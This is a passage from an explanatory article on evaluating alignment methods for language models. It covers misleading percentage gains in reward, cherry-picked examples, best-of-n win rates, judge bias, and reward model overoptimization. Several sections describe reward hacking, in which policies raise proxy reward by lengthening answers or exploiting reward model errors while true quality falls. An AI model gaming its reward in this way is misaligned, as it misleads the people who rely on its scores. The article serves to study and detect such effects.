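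- **Geometric means.** *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) describes the geometric mean as suitable for normalized ratios. In the five-prompt example, the ratios of new score to baseline are 6, 0, 1.25, 1.125 and 1.0625. Their geometric mean is 0, which would be a loss of 100%.
- **Limits on each score.** *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems tune machine learning experiments, limits the score for each task because a small denominator could give one task too much influence. This contains the damage, but on reward scores the arbitrary offsets would decide which prompts reach the limit.
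- **Interquartile means.** Agarwal and colleagues recommend discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averaging the rest. *SACHI* (2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, follows this advice. The percentages that remain after trimming still depend on the offsets.

Averaging the reward differences is simpler. In the five-prompt example, their mean, median and interquartile mean are all 0.5, whatever the offsets. If the differences vary, an interquartile mean protects against a few extreme scores, but it would also hide terrible answers to one prompt in five. Looking at the lowest quarter of the results, which the interquartile mean leaves out, can reveal such rare failures.

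### The best prompt out of a hundred

A single prompt can also mislead if someone picked it for its large score difference. Suppose two policies are identical, and their scores on 100 prompts are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their scores on each prompt has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, so the largest difference averages about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5.

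A lead of 3.5 on one prompt, read as log-odds, means that 97% of people would prefer the response. But the average difference across all 100 prompts will usually be within 0.28 of zero, and another prompt will show a loss of about 3.5. If both policies answered the prompt with the 3.5 lead again, the expected difference would be zero.

Percentages make this worse, because a large difference usually combines an unusually low baseline score with an unusually high new one. If the "baseline" and "new" policies are copies of the same model and average 2, their typical scores on the prompt with the largest gain are about 0.23 and 3.77, a gain of more than 1,500%.

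Sample answers in papers are hard to interpret when readers don't know how they were selected. In their main text, Khanov and colleagues show answers from ARGS and greedy decoding for two prompts but don't say how they chose the prompts, so readers can't tell whether the examples are typical.

There is better evidence about selecting whole datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately worthless method for classifying data such as heartbeats or sensor readings. The researchers reported only twenty datasets from a large public collection, which made the method appear to beat the baseline on all of them. They add that an outsider can hardly ever know whether someone chose a subset before or after seeing the results. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compares two standard classification algorithms on 66 datasets and shows that selective reporting can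 make the one that is worse on average look better.

Selected results can mislead without any dishonesty. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses "cherry-picking" for both deliberate and random selection of a few unrepresentative datasets, since researchers often have ordinary reasons to use only a few, such as limited computing power. It finds that the choice of datasets can distort how good a model looks even when the number of datasets grows.

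### "Up to" and the best of several settings

A claim of "up to" some percentage reports the largest of several results. Suppose a method's true gain is 20% in each of seven tests, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest measured gain will average about 34%.

With reward scores, an "up to" figure also tends to come from the test whose baseline happens to be closest to zero. If a method adds 0.5 to the mean reward in each of three tests, and the baseline means are 0.5, 2 and 10, the gains are 100%, 25% and 5%. A paper could then report a gain of "up to 100%", which is larger than the other two only because that test's baseline is closer to zero.

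*Collab*'s abstract reports a win-tie rate of 71.89%, the third highest of the 21 in the paper's table, which average 64.3%. Readers can't calculate a similar average for the abstract's "up to 1.56x" in reward, because the paper gives only normalized rewards. The normalization subtracts the minimum reward for each dataset. If that minimum is the lowest score of any single response, one very bad response can change the ratio between two averages. Averages of 4 and 5 have a ratio of 1.5 after subtracting a minimum of 2, but only 1.11 after subtracting a minimum of −5.

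*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* reports a similar result more cautiously. The researchers tried controlled decoding at many reward strengths. Under one reward model, the best strength raised the average reward by 0.06, which they called indistinguishable from noise. With a baseline of 0.1, someone could have reported that increase as a 60% gain.

Choosing the version of a method with the highest score, and then reporting that score, has the same effect as choosing the best test. Some researchers who train game-playing algorithms report the average score at the end of training, and others report the highest score at any point during it. The published results for the algorithm CURL, which put it ahead of another called DER, came from a protocol similar to the second. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER by CURL's protocol, DER scored far above CURL's published figure.

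A method's best score also tends to rise with the number of settings researchers try. If every setting of two methods is equally good and the measurement errors are independent, the best of 20 settings for one method will beat the best of 2 for the other by about 1.3 standard errors on average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found such an imbalance when they reanalysed a paper on min-p, a way of choosing tokens. The paper's tests with a language model as judge covered about twice as many settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling and about ten times as many as for basic sampling.

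Schaeffer and colleagues then ran their own tests on school mathematics problems, trying the same number of settings for each method and comparing the best results. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the alternatives. With a different prompt format, it did better than them for 2 of 12 language models. They also split the original paper's human ratings into 12 comparisons. Min-p scored significantly higher in five of these at the usual 5% threshold, but in only one after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

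Khanov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing ARGS's settings on validation data, since lucky scores there couldn't carry over to the test data. But the same reward model scored both sets of prompts, so the chosen settings could still be ones that suit that model's peculiarities. They report only one setting for each sampling baseline.

Luck alone can move a model several places on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between chatbots. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising, but a developer who published only the higher rating would have gained four places. The paper also proves that the highest of several noisy ratings is, on average,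 higher than a single rating, and reports that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Developers have good reasons to test many versions, but the winner's score from that test is biased upward. A fresh round of votes on the chosen version would remove the bias.

### When the reward model does the selecting

Best-of-n keeps the response with the highest reward score out of n, so the selection itself raises the average score. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses scores on average 1.77 points higher than a single response. This is a gain of 118% if the baseline mean is 1.5, but only 18% if it is 10.

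The win rate under the same reward model is just as predictable. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that best-of-n's win rate against a fresh draw from the same policy can't exceed n/(n + 1). Suppose we draw n + 1 responses and pick one at random as the opponent. Without ties, each response is equally likely to have the highest score, so the opponent has it with probability 1/(n + 1). Otherwise, one of the other n has it, and best-of-n wins.

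| n | Win rate under the same reward model, without ties |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 16 | 94% |
| 64 | 98% |

This argument holds regardless of the reward model's quality. Suppose a program scored each response by scrambling its letters into a number. Best-of-16 would still win 94% of comparisons by those scores, but people would prefer the selected responses only about half the time.

Ties lower the win rate. In the Paris example, the starting policy gives each of two answers half the time. Best-of-16 almost always returns the longer one, which beats a fresh draw half the time and ties the other half. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so the win rate is 75%. They show that the win rate comes close to n/(n + 1) when the policy has many possible responses, each with a small probability.

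The formula is still useful for finding bugs. If best-of-16 wins only 70% of comparisons under its own reward model and ties are rare, the code probably has a mistake. But evidence that the responses are better has to come from another source. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the score that selects responses separate from the reward that evaluates them, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The separation matters because the selected response's score keeps rising with n even where accuracy has begun to fall.

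The method also accounts for the search over values of n. For each candidate n, it calculates a cautious lower estimate of the improvement over a single draw, with a margin wide enough to cover all the candidates at once. It then picks the n with the highest lower estimate, or a single draw if no estimate is above zero.

### How to use examples

One example is enough to prove that something can happen. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once, the claim that it never does so is false, however the researcher found the prompt. Examples also show what kind of change a method makes, which an average can't. In the Christmas lights example from Khanov and colleagues, greedy decoding repeats its question. A researcher could count how often such repetition occurs in the full test set.

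*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, argues for publishing reports that focus on a model's shortcomings. Searching for bad answers is appropriate for such a report, as long as it doesn't present them as typical.

Examples meant to show typical behaviour need a selection rule that the results can't influence, and the simplest is a random draw. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) takes every sample it displays at random from a fixed set of 1,024, without anyone inspecting them first. Simple tricks that produce word lists or endless loops score as well as trained language models, or better, on a common automatic measure of text quality. The samples are convincing evidence of this serious fault in the measure because nobody looked for the worst ones.

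Researchers can also preregister their examples by publishing the list of prompts before running the models, so that outsiders can tell whether the reported results are only a subset. Even with both safeguards, a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 20 random responses contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The full distribution of reward differences shows how typical a striking example is. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a curve that shows, for every threshold, the share of results above it. For the two identical policies, this curve would show half the differences above 0, about 1% above 3.3, and about 1% below −3.3. A reader could then see that the prompt with the largest gain is matched by one with a similarly large loss.

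An average difference also needs an interval, calculated by pairing the two methods' scores on each prompt. One way is to subtract the baseline's score from the new method's on every prompt, draw many samples of these differences with replacement, and average each sample. The middle 95% of those averages is a bootstrap confidence interval. Subtracting first removes each prompt's offset, which would otherwise add noise. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's data, 34% to 64% of the variation in scores lay between prompts. If two methods' scores varied in the same way, pairing would make the interval 19% to 40% narrower than treating the two sets of scores as unrelated. Two methods whose separate intervals overlap may therefore still differ clearly in a prompt-by-prompt comparison.

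## Whether a higher reward means a better answer

Even if reward scores had an agreed zero and a unit that matched the odds of human choices, a higher reward might not mean a better answer. The reward difference between two methods would then predict how often people prefer the new one, but the prediction would come from a network trained on a limited set of comparisons. It could be wrong about exactly those responses that raised the score.

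A reward score is a proxy, a stand-in for the quality that people care about. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) distinguish several ways in which optimizing a proxy can go wrong. In the mildest, the score is the true quality plus random error. If both follow normal distributions and are independent, a response that scores s points above average is better than average by an expected

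s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

If the reward model's errors have the same variance as true quality, a response that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average, because part of a high score is usually error. This kind of error exaggerates the expected improvement but doesn't reverse it.

Answer quality can fall when optimization produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In the Paris example, the annotator preferred the longer of two answers. A reward model trained on many such pairs may score long answers highly even when the extra words no longer help. A policy trained on its scores will then write longer and longer answers.

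### Gold scores and proxy scores

Measuring this effect directly would take a great many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, in place of human judges. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true quality of a response. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

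They shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, so all their gains are differences rather than percentages.

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

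where α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α reflects how much true quality the optimization gains at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000.

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the score returns to its starting value at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

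The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the proxy gain equals d. The real proxy scores rose roughly in line with d at large distances, though no simple formula fitted them well.

| n | KL divergence | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

A paper that reported a proxy gain of 3 would appear to show three times the improvement of a paper that reported 1, even though the gold gains are equal. Readers can't tell from the proxy gain alone which side of the peak in gold reward the policy is on.

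Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, and so did more training data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores, which are the scores that papers report, than policies trained without it, but their gold scores were not measurably higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

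The experiment's main weakness is that the gold judge is itself a reward model. Networks of similar design may share errors that people don't make, so the gap between proxy scores and human preferences could be larger than the gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers also note that human labels can differ from what people really want, such as when a response only appears to do what the labeler intended.

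### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimization and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. It measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold model scores. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Over-optimization therefore also occurs in policies trained without an explicit reward score.

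A program can check the answers to mathematical problems, so no judge is needed. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 responses to each problem and used four public reward models to select among them. With the smallest reward model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose and then fell as n grew, while the reward score kept rising. The table shows the change in accuracy at n = 8,192, relative to a single response from the language model Phi-3-Mini.

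| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +21.7% |

The selection raised the reward score in every case, but accuracy rose only with some reward models. Larger ones were not always better, since the 3-billion-parameter model did best on the harder problems.

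A large n is risky because it makes even a rare scoring error likely to affect which response is returned. Suppose one response in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any other response. Best-of-4 would return such a response 0.4% of the time, best-of-1,000 63% of the time, and best-of-8,192 almost always. The fault would barely affect the reward model's results in a test on ordinary pairs, because only about one pair in 500 would contain such a response.

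Huang and colleagues also tested a more cautious selection method, which limits how strongly a high score can favour a rare response. This method changed the result on GSM8K from −5.6% to +0.9% with the smallest reward model, but made little difference with the two largest.

Newer work asks how much true improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model the true rewards of responses as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the true gain can't exceed

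σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further from its starting point can't raise this ceiling, though it can still raise the reward score.

The ceiling rises very slowly with data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold gain, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57.1% for a line in M. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the slow growth. Like Gao and colleagues, they used no human judges.

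True reward doesn't always peak and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy differs from the true reward only by a constant, true reward doesn't fall under best-of-n, however large n is. It also summarizes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

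### How much of the gain is length

A reward gain can also come from a single trait of the responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined length, using PPO to train LLaMA-7B policies on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of long answers to questions (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack), and conversations with automatically generated preferences (RLCD).

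To separate the effect of length from other causes, researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward in each bin changed after training. They then averaged these changes, weighting each bin by its number of responses. On WebGPT, the total reward gain was 0.82, but the gain among responses of similar length was only 0.02, so 98% of the improvement came from writing longer answers. That estimate is shaky because few WebGPT responses from before and after training were of similar length, but in a run with a stronger KL penalty, the share due to length was still 85%.

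The paper also gives mean rewards, from which one can calculate percentage gains. The differences between these means don't exactly match the gains in the length analysis. The preference column shows how often a panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's.

| Dataset | Mean reward before and after | Percentage gain | Preference for trained policy | Mean length in tokens | Share of gain not due to length |
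|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | −0.45, 0.25 | −156% | 58% | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.05, 0.74 | 1,380% | 58% | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 4.4, 5.5 | 25% | 63% | 59, 94 | 27% |

The dataset with a gain of 25% had the highest preference rate, and the datasets with gains of −156% and 1,380% had equal rates. Most of the spread in percentage gains comes from the reward scale's arbitrary zero, but the length shares would be just as worrying on a perfect scale.

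Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting policy in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned reward. By this test, training on the learned reward improved the policy about as much as training on length alone.

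Longer answers are sometimes better. They can contain more information, and the simulated annotators may have preferred them for that reason or may have been biased toward length. But length can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons, even though these responses were longer on average than those from the policy trained on length alone. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the trained policy reached its target length by writing more descriptively.

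Removing the effect of length is difficult. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length in direct preference optimization did not eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse.

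### Reward models that agree until someone optimizes them

If reward scores tracked quality closely, a policy that improved under one reward model should also improve under another of equal accuracy. For each task, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed. The models performed similarly on ordinary test data. But once the researchers optimized a policy against one of them, the models could give the policy's responses very different rewards, and training on one model's scores did not reliably raise the scores from another.

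Two reward models can fit all the comparisons in the preference data and still disagree about unfamiliar responses, because the data don't determine how to score them. Optimizing a policy against one model favors unfamiliar responses that this model overrates. A reported gain can therefore depend on the random seed used to train the reward model, which has nothing to do with the policy.

Averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) helps to the extent that the models' errors are independent. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared by all the models and half independent. Averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 0.6, and averaging 100 reduces it only to 0.505. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also distinguishes the independent mistakes that ensembles can remove from the shared ones they can't.

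In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles did better than single reward models, and they did best when their members came from separate pretraining runs rather than only separate fine-tuning runs. They still didn't eliminate the problem, because every member shared some errors. Agreement among reward models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, especially if they were built from the same pretrained model or trained on the same data.

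### Accurate reward models and good policies

Papers often cite the reward model's accuracy as evidence that a gain in reward means better answers. Accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher, measured on a fixed set of responses. Training a policy with that reward model changes the responses, so accuracy on the fixed set doesn't establish the quality of the trained policy.

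For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues had nine well-regarded reward models each score 16 responses that the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model and prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response, as the winner, with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one, as the loser. They then trained a copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimization and entered the nine copies in Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which response.

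The untrained language model had an Elo rating of 1178. Five of the trained copies ranked above it, with ratings from 1189 to 1216, and four ranked slightly below, from 1172 to 1176. The best copy's lead of 38 points means people would prefer it to the original about 55% of the time. The four low ratings are within the margin of error of the original's, so training probably did those copies no harm. But it did not improve their ratings either, even though each had learned to imitate the responses that its reward model scored highest.

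Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained with the largest one, which had 340 billion parameters, finished last of the nine, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters produced a better policy than the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family. Among these reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench tended to produce policies that voters rated lower.

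Accuracy on a new set of 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena predicted the ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Using each reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt, instead of its average accuracy, raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which the reward model is weak. These figures are rough because they come from nine reward models, one starting model and one training method.

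RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, tests whether reward models can pick the one correct response out of four. In the paper that introduced it, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses (best-of-16 sampling) on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on these tasks was 0.87.

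For reinforcement learning, they trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a version of Tulu, a family of open language models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests. The table shows four of the 17. (The last two columns use different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Result of best-of-16 | Result of reinforcement learning |
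|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, same data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained too aggressively | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, with winners and losers swapped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 at picking the best of 16 responses. Yet reinforcement learning with it barely improved the policy, while a reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the policy's average by 6 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to reward models working best when they came from the same line of language models as the policy. They also worked less well when trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. The benchmark was good at identifying terrible reward models but poor at ranking decent ones. Among reward models that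 matched the policy in both respects, any benchmark score from about 50 to 69 led to nearly the same result.

How well accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the test used to measure accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and found that accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. Their accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the resulting policies, while a measure that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. In both papers, the better predictor was a test the paper introduced, so others need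 to confirm these contrasts.

### When reward and quality rise together

The evidence that a higher reward means a better answer is strongest under light optimization. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose before it fell. All three PPO policies in the length study beat their starting points in simulated preferences, whatever caused the improvement. Accurate reward models usually select better responses than inaccurate ones in best-of-16 sampling, where the correlation is 0.87 and the KL divergence is at most 1.8. Even at n = 8,192, where that limit is 8.0, three of Huang and colleagues' four reward models improved accuracy on both sets of mathematics problems. A developer who optimizes moderately against a good reward model can therefore reasonably expect a higher average reward to mean better responses.

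That expectation concerns only the direction of the change, not its size, and no particular KL divergence guarantees it. On a coding benchmark, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models were over-optimized within 32 samples. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe amount for one method can't be used as a limit for the other. They also note that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially.

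*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions with a proxy reward. It reports the model's accuracy at three early points in training, measured on 84 questions the model had not seen.

| Training step | KL divergence (approximate) | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.001 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.002 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.007 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

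Between the first and last rows, the reward rose by 0.262, which is 75% of the size of its starting value, while correct answers fell from 42 to 28. On a larger test of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and got only 4 right that the original had answered incorrectly. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

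## Win rate and other measures to report instead

A preference dataset records which of two responses people chose, so a natural measure of a policy is how often people choose its responses. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that among measures based on preference data alone, only a form of win rate meets two basic conditions.

### Why preference data lead to win rate

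The measure has to turn a policy, a set of prompts, an opponent and people's preferences into one number. Zhang and Ranganath require two things of it:

- **Preference-consistency.** Suppose there is only one prompt, and the policy and its opponent each have one response to it. The measure must then depend only on the probability that people prefer the policy's response, and must rise with that probability.
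- **Prevalence-consistency.** The measure must weight each case by how often it occurs. If 70% of prompts are about geography and 30% about poetry, the overall result must be 0.7 times the geography result plus 0.3 times the poetry result. The same rule applies to mixtures of the policy's responses and of the opponent's.

The proof starts with one prompt and one response on each side. In this case, preference-consistency implies that the measure equals h(P), where P is the probability that people prefer the policy's response and h is some increasing function. Every larger evaluation is a mixture of such cases, and prevalence-consistency requires combining them by a weighted average. The measure must therefore be the average of h(P) over the prompts, the policy's responses and the opponent's responses. If h(P) = P, this is the ordinary win rate.

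In the Paris example, the starting policy gives each answer half the time and the trained policy gives the longer one 90% of the time. Four pairings are possible:

| Trained policy's answer | Starting policy's answer | How often | Chance that people prefer the trained policy's answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Longer | 45% | 50% | 0 |
| Longer | Shorter | 45% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Shorter | Longer | 5% | 23% | −1.2 |
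| Shorter | Shorter | 5% | 50% | 0 |

The weighted average of the probabilities is 61%, which is the ordinary win rate. The weighted average of the log-odds is 0.48, which is also the difference in mean reward between the two policies. Zhang and Ranganath explain that these two quantities are equal because, under the Bradley-Terry model, average reward is a win rate with h as the logit function, plus a constant equal to the opponent's average reward. Here that constant is 1.5, so the trained policy's mean reward is 0.48 + 1.5 = 1.98.

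Subtracting the baseline's mean reward removes this constant, but dividing by the baseline's mean reintroduces it. Zhang and Ranganath don't discuss percentage gains, but percentage gains don't meet their conditions. For a single pair of responses, the percentage gain is 100 times the log-odds divided by the opponent's score, so two pairs with the same preference probability can have different gains. Percentage gains also violate prevalence-consistency. In the earlier two-prompt test set, the gain was 32% on the Paris question and 12.8% on the goldfish poem. These average 22.4%, but the gain in the overall mean was 20%.

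If people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, even the reward difference no longer determines the win rate. Under Bradley-Terry, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C 77.8% of the time. But if people instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time, a reward model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons would give all three responses the same score. Replacing B with A would then produce a reward difference of 0, although the win rate is 67%.

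The theorem doesn't rule out all other measures. It covers only evaluations based entirely on preferences, so it isn't an argument against checking whether mathematical answers are correct. Prevalence-consistency is also debatable, because it excludes medians and worst cases, and the developer of a medical chatbot might care most about its worst answers. The theorem also doesn't specify h, so it doesn't determine whether an improvement from 60% to 70% should count for more than one from 99% to 99.9%. The best reason to prefer the ordinary win rate is that readers can understand it without knowing anything about reward models.

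### Choosing an opponent

A 70% win rate is more impressive against a strong opponent than a weak one. Many benchmarks compare every language model with the same opponent, called an anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor affects model rankings. They had language models judge every pairing of 22 models on 750 prompts, and ranked the models by all the results. Then they ranked them again using only the comparisons with a single anchor.

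With one judge and the mid-level model Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.957, so they ordered about 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently. With o3, the strongest model, as the anchor, the correlation was 0.818, and the rankings differed on about 21 pairs. o3 was a worse anchor because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts didn't help rank the others. Across five judges, the choice of anchor affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge did.

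This is mainly a problem for leaderboards. An alignment paper usually tries to improve a particular policy or method, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using that as the opponent. They also advise researchers with up to three models to compare every pair. A win rate against a shared baseline is a poor substitute for comparing two new methods directly.

### Counting ties

Suppose a new method wins 40 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 30. Its reported result could be any of these:

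| Treatment of ties | Result |
|---|---|
| A win for neither side | 40% |
| Half a win for each side | 55% |
| Left out | 57% |
| Counted with the new method's wins (win-tie rate) | 70% |

Researchers use all four rules for counting ties. For instance, *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither agent. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks agents by people's votes, counts it as half a win for each. Publishing the wins, ties and losses separately lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

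*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that predict ties. In one, a contestant of strength p1 beats one of strength p0 with probability p1/(p1 + νp0), where ν is at least 1 and a larger ν means more ties. If ν is 1.5 and the contestants are equally strong, each wins 40% of the time and they tie the other 20%.

A tie doesn't always mean that two responses are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets of votes comparing AI models, in which 30% to 40% of votes were ties. Ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later results by 1% to 3%. A voter may also call a tie because both responses are bad, so *CoArena* records "both unacceptable" as a separate label.

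The number of ties even depends on how the models pick their tokens. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) had pairs of models use the same random numbers when sampling, which makes similar models more likely to write similar text. This raised the number of ties between a language model with 8 billion parameters and a compressed version of it by 24%. Sharing random numbers also changed the ranking of the models by average win rate. Researchers should therefore describe how they sampled the responses as well as how they judged them.

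### Judges that depend on order

Human comparisons are expensive, so most win rates come from language model judges, some of which favour the response shown first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When ties weren't allowed, swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent.

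*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the language model judges of 2026. The two papers tested different judges on different material, so a researcher can't assume that a particular judge is free of position bias.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. A judge that always picks the first response then gives each method a win rate of 50%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that averaging both orders reduced position bias in stronger judges by 17% to 44% compared with choosing an order at random.

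Averaging the verdicts from both orders pulls the win rate toward 50% when the verdicts are unreliable. If the winner changes with the order on 53% of prompts, a method that wins on all the remaining prompts has a win rate of only 73.5%. A win rate near 50% can therefore mean that two methods are equally good or that the judge can't tell them apart. Reporting how often the order changed the verdict helps readers distinguish these cases.

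Swapping can also make judges less accurate. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of deliberately misleading pairs. Researchers can check for this by testing their procedure on pairs where they know which response is better.

### Preferences that go in circles

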